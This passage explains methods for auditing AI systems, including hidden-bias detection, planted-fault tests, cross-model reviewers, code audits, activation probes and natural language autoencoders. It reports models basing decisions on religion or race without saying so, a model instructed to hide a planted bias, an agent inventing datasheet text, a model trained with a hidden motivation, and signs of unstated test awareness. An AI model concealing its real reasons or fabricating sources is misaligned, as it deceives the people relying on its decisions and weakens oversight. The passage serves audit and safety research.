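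Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate this comparison to find influences that a language model leaves out of its written reasoning. They use the word "bias" for any factor that systematically shifts decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing the tested model's decisions, and proposes factors that might sway them, such as religion or writing style.
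2. A second model writes two versions of each application that differ only in that factor. A third model rates a sample of the pairs, and the researchers drop the factor if fewer than 75% of the pairs are free of other important changes.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, and the researchers test whether the factor shifts its decisions.
4. Another model reads the reasoning for the pairs with different decisions. If more than 30% cite the factor as a reason, the researchers drop it, because the influence is already visible.

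The third step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair that received the same decision twice. If the factor has no effect, the remaining pairs should split about equally between the two directions, like tosses of a fair coin. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test can use

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Chance alone produces a z above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time.

#### Religion in loan decisions

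One of the tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 the role of a loan officer and varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 92 approvals. The probability of a result at least this extreme by chance was about one in a million. That difference and probability would both result if changing the sentence reversed 350 decisions, 221 in favor of the minority religion and 129 against it, since z would be 92 ÷ √350, or 4.9.

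In one pair, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version, but in the other it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion in either version.

A single pair like this proves little, because the model's answers vary at random and it answered each version only once. Some decisions would have flipped even if the two versions had been identical. The surplus of about 92 flips in one direction shows that religion had an effect, but it does not identify the applicants affected.

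The model cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions, well below the 30% limit. This figure may understate how often the model disclosed religion's influence, because when a decision flips at random there is no influence to mention. If religion caused only the surplus of 92 flips, and all of the roughly 43 citations (12.4% of 350 flips) fell among those, the model cited religion in nearly half of the decisions that religion changed. Giving the model the same version twice would show how many flips are random.

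#### Seven models and three tasks

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025 by Google, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and Anthropic on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They report 52 influences that the models did not mention, which shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The number of distinct influences is smaller because the method often tests one factor in several ways, such as the six versions of gender in hiring.

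All the findings about gender favoured women, and all those about race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Among the less predictable findings, two of Google's Gemma models preferred loan applications written in formal language, and QwQ-32B preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not require it. In one pair of loan applications, a janitor stated an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong when it described him as African American.

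Models may mention an influence in one task but not in another. Three of the models favored loan applicants with good English but seldom mentioned it. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English shifted decisions by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported influences, but it was cited in the reasoning 79% of the time, so it did not count as unmentioned. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned influences in university admissions, largely because it speculated openly about applicants' backgrounds. A model with few unmentioned influences may still have many that it mentions.

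#### Guarding against false findings

If an auditor tests 100 factors that have no effect, about five will pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of factors tested. With 100 factors, each must pass at the 0.05% level. They also examine the results in stages, which creates more opportunities for false positives, so they require much stronger evidence at the early stages. They drop factors that are very unlikely to pass, which cuts the cost of testing by about a third.

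These rules limit the chance of any false finding to 5% for each combination of model and task. With 21 combinations, about one could still contain a false finding.

About a third of the 52 findings have a published 95% range that includes zero, which seems to contradict the strict tests. This is probably because the formula for the ranges treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing. For religion, the published range is 0.4 to 7.0 points, but a paired formula using the split above gives about 2 to 5 points.

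Statistical corrections do not help if the two versions differ in more than the intended factor. When the researchers tried to vary the length of CVs, the longer versions also listed more achievements, so a preference for them could have been reasonable. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors, including this one, but it depends on a language model's judgement. When one of the researchers rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale, 80% of the ratings were within one point of the model's.

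The method can also miss real influences. It tests only the factors that a model proposes, and its strict thresholds often exclude effects smaller than 4 or 5 points. Five repeats of the loan test on one Gemma model found an effect of gender every time, but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a system has no hidden influences.

Comparing two versions also misses any error that appears in both. If the museum's system dates a letter to 1843 no matter what the auditor changes in the scan, the date may still be wrong.

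### Planting faults to test the search

An auditor can check how well a search works by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Arcuschin and colleagues did this by instructing a Gemma model to let a given factor decide its loan approvals and to hide this in its reasoning. They planted 40 secret biases, using 20 factors in both directions, and their method found 34. It missed the other six because the model that checked whether the reasoning mentioned the factor mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention.

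The 85% success rate probably does not carry over to natural influences. The researchers instructed the model to always approve or reject according to the factor, a much stronger effect than 3.7 points. They also chose the 20 factors from those their method had proposed, so the test could not show whether the method would propose such factors in the first place. The document searches in the previous section avoided this problem because reviewers had drawn the hidden test documents at random from real ones.

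#### Faults that match the detector's rules

In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) studied agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. During development, they noticed that one model gave correct values without opening the datasheet. A setting that forced its output into the answer format had also prevented it from using its tools, so it answered without them and made up the source text. A comparison with reference answers found nothing wrong, and the fault was visible only in the log of tool calls.

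They then wrote a detector with two rules. One flags an agent that never navigated the datasheet, and the other flags an agent that navigated it but never used the text search or the table extraction tool. To test the detector, they planted 50 faults by withholding the navigation tools in 25 runs and the search and table tools in another 25. The detector found all 50. As Ye and Lin acknowledge, the planted faults guaranteed this result, because an agent cannot call a tool it does not have. The test shows that the rules work as written, but not that they catch other silent failures.

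The detector also raised no false alarms on 207 normal runs, but these runs repeated the same 25 lookup tasks on three models. If runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, it is better to count the 25 tasks than the 207 runs, and the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 11%. If all 207 runs were independent, the upper limit would be 1.4%.

Ye and Lin next tried faults that the rules do not cover. In one test the tools returned nothing, and in another they returned text from the wrong datasheet. The agent gave no answer in 92 of the 100 runs. It gave a wrong answer in the other eight, and in six of those it had correctly read the wrong datasheet. The detector cannot catch such errors because the agent made all the tool calls that the rules require.

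#### Corrected in silence

A detector can also overlook an agent that notices a fault. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3. The agent continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy, and reached the right answer. A detector that looks for repeated calculations records that the agent checked nothing.

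The researchers tested eight models on 500 problems, twice each. They call a fault decidable if the log shows whether the agent later used the wrong value or replaced it. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Used the wrong value | Replaced it quietly | Replaced it after repeating the calculation or remarking on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
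| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 57% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 42% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2% | 10% | 88% |

An auditor who counted only repeated calculations would conclude that Mistral Large 3 almost never catches a calculator error, although the model replaced 90% of the wrong values. The auditor would also get no warning that the calculator was faulty.

The percentages for quiet replacement are approximate. The software detects a remark by searching for set phrases, so it can miss unusual wording, and it has no access to reasoning that a model does not reveal. Two people labelled 60 faults without seeing the software's results. Judged against their labels, 75% to 87% of the cases the software marked as quiet were correct, and it found 50% to 71% of the quiet cases they identified.

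The detector for repeated calculations also makes the opposite mistake, counting any repeated call as a check even when the agent is stuck in a loop. When one of the researchers reviewed its labels, agreement was only modest (kappa = 0.29), and most of the disagreements came from this error.

Agents did far worse when they could not work out the answer themselves. In a second task, they looked up the energies of molecules in a database that sometimes returned a wrong value. They used the wrong value in 681 of 702 decidable cases and repeated the lookup for only 2 of 718 faults. The five models tested on both tasks also accepted wrong calculator results more often with these unfamiliar numbers, in 63% of cases compared with 11% in the arithmetic problems. The calculator's errors were of a different kind in the two tasks, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Planting faults in easy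 arithmetic would therefore give an auditor far too much confidence in how an agent handles measurements it cannot recompute.

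## Second opinions from other models and from internal states

When an agent cannot recompute a measurement, a different model might give the right value or a better way to check it, and asking one costs far less than asking an expert. But a second model doesn't help with errors that both models miss.

The share of missed errors that a second reviewer catches is

catch rate = 1 − P(both miss) ÷ P(first misses)

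In the worked example, the system's flags missed 300 of its 800 errors, or 37.5%. Suppose a second model with the same miss rate reads the unflagged answers. It catches about 188 of the 300 errors if its misses are independent of the system's, and none if it misses exactly the same errors. In both cases it would find 62.5% of all 800 errors, so a reviewer's overall recall does not show how many additional errors it catches.

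Most reviewers fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the overlap into two parts:

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With both miss rates at 37.5%, the formula gives these results:

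| Correlation between misses | Silent errors caught, out of 300 | Silent errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 | 112 |
| 0.25 | 141 | 159 |
| 0.5 | 94 | 206 |
| 1 | 0 | 300 |

An auditor needs reference answers to estimate the correlation, because errors that both reviewers missed look like agreement on the truth.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two published figures on how often models make the same errors seem to contradict each other. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match 33% of the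 time.

The figures differ mainly because they are percentages of different sets of questions. Suppose model A consistently gives a wrong answer to 100 questions. Model B gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and on 18 of the 30 it gives the same wrong answer as A. Kim and colleagues' measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, even though B repeated only 18% of A's errors. If B gives the same wrong answer every time on just 10 of those 18, Tan and colleagues' measure is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%.

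The 18% matters most to an auditor who compares the two models' answers, because the other 82 errors produce a disagreement. So does every question that A got right and B got wrong. The 60% does not measure how many errors a comparison would miss, because it leaves out the questions that B answered correctly. The 9.6% is probably too low for this purpose, since an error that B gave in 14 of 15 samples would not count as shared. It also comes from a single pair of models, the second five times the size of the first.

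Kim and colleagues' 60% figure does not prove that the models share a cause of error either. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so both people and models choose them more often. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake.

Still, some of the agreement is hard to explain this way. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from the same company shared more errors than others, and more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies. An auditor who replaces a weak reviewer with a strong one therefore gets fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match those of the system under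 audit.

Shared errors also distort tests that use the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that such tests made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The tests made stronger models look worse, because those models lost points for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

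### Choosing a reviewer from another family

Developers often choose a reviewer from a different model family in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether the same claims were true. They read the verdicts both from the models' answers and from probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They used two kinds of probe. One compares the average activity for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The table gives the results for the probes:

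| Kind of probe | Pair of models | Correlation between errors | False claims that both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Using different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. The formula above shows why. Suppose the first model accepts 20% of false claims. If the reviewer is from the same family, with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. A reviewer from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. But if that reviewer accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, the share rises to 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

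Two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs, which put mixed pairs at a disadvantage. Without them, mixed pairs did about one percentage point better with the first kind of probe and no better with the second. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. An auditor should test the particular pair of models on cases with reference answers, because choosing models from different families guarantees very little.

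#### Shared errors that cause a contradiction

An auditor does not need reference answers to prove that two models share some errors. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

But two models can also both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their verdicts are then consistent and look the same as if both models had judged both claims correctly. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The auditor can prove those 6 shared errors but cannot detect the other 4.

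The models had a strong tendency to answer "yes", which produces many contradictions. After the researchers adjusted for this, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the set of claims. A more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate, so training a reviewer to be consistent could make its errors harder to find.

### Automated audits of code

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how many errors remain undetected after many readings by several models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short programming problems. Dong kept the 110 programs that passed the tests the model could see but failed a larger set of hidden tests, so every error had already escaped one check. The auditing models saw the problem, the visible tests and the program. A program counted as flagged if at least one reading found a fault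 serious enough to block it.

One reading by GPT-5.6-terra flagged 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings together flagged 30%. Twenty readings from three model families flagged 53 of the 110 and missed 57. Forty readings from six families still missed 32. (Dong counts individual models as families. The five auditing models that the paper describes come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so reviewers from more companies might find more.)

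Extra readings also produced more false alarms. Eight readings by GPT-5.6-terra flagged 16% of a sample of correct programs, and the twenty readings from three families flagged 36%. These would be the results if reviewers with the same rates read the 9,000 unflagged answers in the worked example:

| Reviewers | Errors flagged, out of 300 | Right answers flagged, out of 8,700 | Share of flags that are errors |
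|---|---|---|---|
| Eight readings by one model | 90 | 1,392 | 6.1% |
| Twenty readings from three families | 145 | 3,132 | 4.4% |

A person checking the second set of flags would find an error in about one case in 23, compared with one in 30 when checking at random, so the second opinion would have saved little work. The flags would be more useful on a collection with more errors, which is another reason to estimate the error rate from a random sample first.

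#### Errors that the problem statement does not settle

Many of the errors the auditors missed may have been impossible to identify from the information they had. Two AI raters agreed that in 44 of the 57 programs missed by three families, the problem statement did not determine the result that the hidden tests expected. For example, if a problem statement doesn't specify what a function should return for an empty list, a reviewer can see that the program returns zero but can't tell whether that is wrong. Another model would have the same difficulty, however different its training, so the remedy is to ask the person who wrote the problem.

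This explanation is tentative because Dong planned the classification only after seeing the results, no human rated the programs, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study. The six families still flagged 43 of the 68 programs that both raters put in the unclear-problem group.

Dong added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, asking it to look for behaviour that the visible tests do not cover. In a single reading of 56 defective programs, this raised the number flagged from 10 to 25. The change may also have increased false alarms on correct programs, but the sample was too small to be sure.

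A single catch rate can be misleading, as Dong's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show. Sonnet is a stronger model from the same company as the programmer, Haiku. It blocked only 3.6% of the defective programs in eight readings, but it flagged 59% of them when Dong counted every reported problem, including minor ones. GPT-5.6-terra flagged 34.5% by the same rule. Sonnet's low blocking rate therefore doesn't establish that it shared Haiku's blind spots, since it reported many faults without rating them serious enough to block the program. Sonnet also flagged 34% of the correct programs, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6-terra, and the two models used different sampling settings, so the comparison can't show whether a reviewer from the same company is worse.

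#### Recalculating a false result

A second model is more useful when it can work out the answer for itself. In another test, Dong created 25 reports of scientific calculations, each with a false result. The same false value appeared in the report, the results file and the log. Software that traced each number to its source passed all 25, because the records agreed with one another. A model that also read the code flagged 23 and correctly identified the fault in 21 of these, usually by redoing the calculation. In one case, it worked out that a reported value of 1,000 should be 1.

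The tracing software was still better suited to its own task, and it caught all 49 reports in which the records disagreed. The model also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be correct. Eight of these flags were justified, because Dong had introduced mistakes while preparing the reports, and the other four were the model's errors.

Small calculations like these suit a model that reads and works through a page of code. But in a third test, on tables of 120 rows, the model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with shuffled target values. A short program can find duplicated rows with certainty, so the auditor should use one for such faults.

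### Why adding reviewers may not help

Audits can fail to be independent for reasons other than the choice of model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

1. Who controls and pays the auditor?
2. Do the auditor and the audited system share components, such as a base model, software tools or safety filters?
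3. Who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing?

The whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades. An outside firm might earn a high grade for the first question, but the audit still gets a low grade if the firm uses the same model as the system under audit. Even with a different model, the grade would be low if the audit relied on logs that the company could edit.

To explain the second question, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering of failures with a common cause. Suppose that 120 of the 300 silent errors come from a false belief that the system shares with every available reviewer, and that each reviewer independently misses half of the other 180. One reviewer leaves 120 + 90 = 210 errors undetected, three leave about 142, and ten leave about 120. Adding more such reviewers cannot reduce the total below 120, but a single reviewer without the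 false belief could find some of those errors.

They also give a formula for the number of independent opinions that n reviewers are worth when their verdicts are averaged:

effective number of reviewers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

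The argument is more useful than the paper's estimates of how many faults different audits would find. Those estimates rest on assumed values, including the share of misses with a common cause, so they do not measure how well real audits work.

Reviewers with no components in common can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. A human expert with no connection to the system may therefore also miss its errors on the hardest cases, unless the expert has better evidence.

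Unaltered evidence can also be incomplete. In one set of 3,413 public web addresses that the paper discusses, 74 returned exactly as much data as the reading tool could accept, so the tool probably cut off the rest. A secure digital fingerprint would show that nobody had changed these records, but it would not reveal the missing part. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state whether the tool finished reading and what it left out.

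### Reading a model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to look for errors that the model's answer does not reveal. To build one, an auditor collects answers that people have marked right or wrong using reference answers, records the model's activations for each answer, and trains the classifier to predict the mark. The probe can then score new answers without reference answers. Because it learns to detect errors from the marked examples, it may work poorly on kinds of error that those examples do not include.

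Probes need access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely get. Gulati and Wunder tested whether this access is worth having by comparing a probe with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, using three open models and two sets of mathematics problems. In their test, a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, starting with the most suspicious.

The probe found a larger share of errors than the model's own estimate did in all six combinations of model and problem set, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma got about 80 of the 1,319 problems wrong. Using the probe to choose 66 answers to check would find about 39 of these errors, compared with about 21 using Gemma's own estimate.

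Small gains in error recall can be misleading when a model makes many errors. Llama 3.1 8B got about half of the problems wrong on MATH, the harder problem set, so a reviewer who checks 5% of its answers can find at most about 10% of the errors. Selecting answers with the probe caught 10.1% of the errors, which means that nearly every selected answer was wrong. Selecting them with the model's own estimate caught 8.0%, so about one in five selected answers was right.

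#### When the questions change

The probes did worse on questions that differed from their training examples. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one problem set and applied it to the other, its AUROC fell in all six tests, by 0.04 to 0.27. In five of the six, the model's own estimate then did better than the probe. The two tests also used different numerical precision and limits on answer length, so the change of questions may not explain the whole drop.

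In the worst case, a probe trained on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.60 on MATH, while a simple classifier scored 0.77 using features such as the solution's length and number of digits. An auditor could calculate those features from the text without access to the model. Before using a probe, an auditor should therefore compare it with simpler methods on the questions being audited, and repeat the comparison after any change to the model or its settings.

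#### Adding a second model's activity

The earlier comparison of detectors showed that probes also do worse on errors that a model repeats every time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Tan and colleagues gave Llama's answers to Qwen2.5-14B, trained a second probe on Qwen's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC on these errors to 0.87.

The improvement could come from the second model's different view or simply from its greater ability. Tan and colleagues also tested four different second models on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825:

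| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With the two large models, the second model's probe alone produced all or nearly all of the gain. The two small models did slightly worse than the original on their own but still improved the combined score, so they seem to have added information the original lacked. Choosing a second model from another family helped a little at each size. These differences are small, though, and come from one set of questions.

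Gorbett and colleagues also found that a model's ability mattered more than combining models. They looked for false claims that two models had both accepted. A detector that used both models' activations did no better than one that used only the better model's. Probes trained simply to separate true claims from false ones did better than either detector, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the same claims.

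Their results also count against treating a probe as an independent reviewer, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' "yes" or "no" answers. Pairs of probes accepted the same false claim less often than pairs of models did (9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3%), but this was because the probes made fewer errors.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so an auditor who does not know what to look for needs a method that can suggest possibilities. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that turns activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction.

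This training needs no labelled examples, but it does not test whether the descriptions are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions often contain made-up details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. The general theme is more reliable than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

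The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. Before Claude Opus 4.6 finished a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that, at least in this case, the description captured something that influenced the output.

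Descriptions can also point auditors to evidence they can check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Following this lead, the researchers found faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in other languages.

#### Searching for a hidden motivation

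Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An AI auditor had to work out the motivation behind them. Some tools had succeeded in earlier tests by helping the auditor find the training data responsible, but here the auditor had no access to that data.

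The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translated activations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. Because it failed at least 85% of the time even with the translations, a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motivation. For example, an auditor who initially considered a hidden motivation 50% likely would still consider it about 46% likely after one failed search, assuming a 15% success rate and no false alarms.

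The researchers knew the right answer in this test because they had planted the motivation, but they did not have one when they looked for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test without saying so. The descriptions showed such signs in 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and less than 1% of the time in ordinary conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found fewer signs after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Both results would be expected if the method worked, but they do not show that any particular description was correct.

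Demand for such methods is growing because models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who reads only these models' output may therefore miss more than before. But translating activations is slow because the method writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical for every token of a long transcript.

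### Errors that leave no internal trace

The hidden motivation was information inside the model that did not appear in its answers. A model may also be wrong because it has learned something false or lacks the relevant fact. Reading its activations can reveal what it has learned but cannot supply evidence the model never had.

In the two-worlds example, the museum's system receives the same scan whether the letter dates from 1843 or 1853, so its activations and any probe's score are also the same. If historians had marked enough similar letters, the probe might learn that the system often misdates letters on old paper. The probe could then flag the letter for a historian, but it would do so in both worlds, including the one where the system's date is right.

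Probe scores do not show whether the model had any information that its answer was wrong. Gulati and Wunder point out that a model's judgement of its own answer usually agrees with the reference answer. A probe trained on reference answers may therefore have learned to detect what the model treats as true instead of what is true. Such a probe would fail when the model believes something false, which may partly explain why Tan and colleagues' probe did worse on self-consistent errors. Its AUROC of 0.79 was still well above chance, so the activations contained some useful signal, but that signal might reflect doubt about the particular answer or only the difficulty of the question.

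A second model can help detect a false belief if it has learned the correct fact from another source. For example, it might identify the letter's author and have learned that this person was a child in 1843. If it has no more information about the letter than the first model, it needs access to the postal register.
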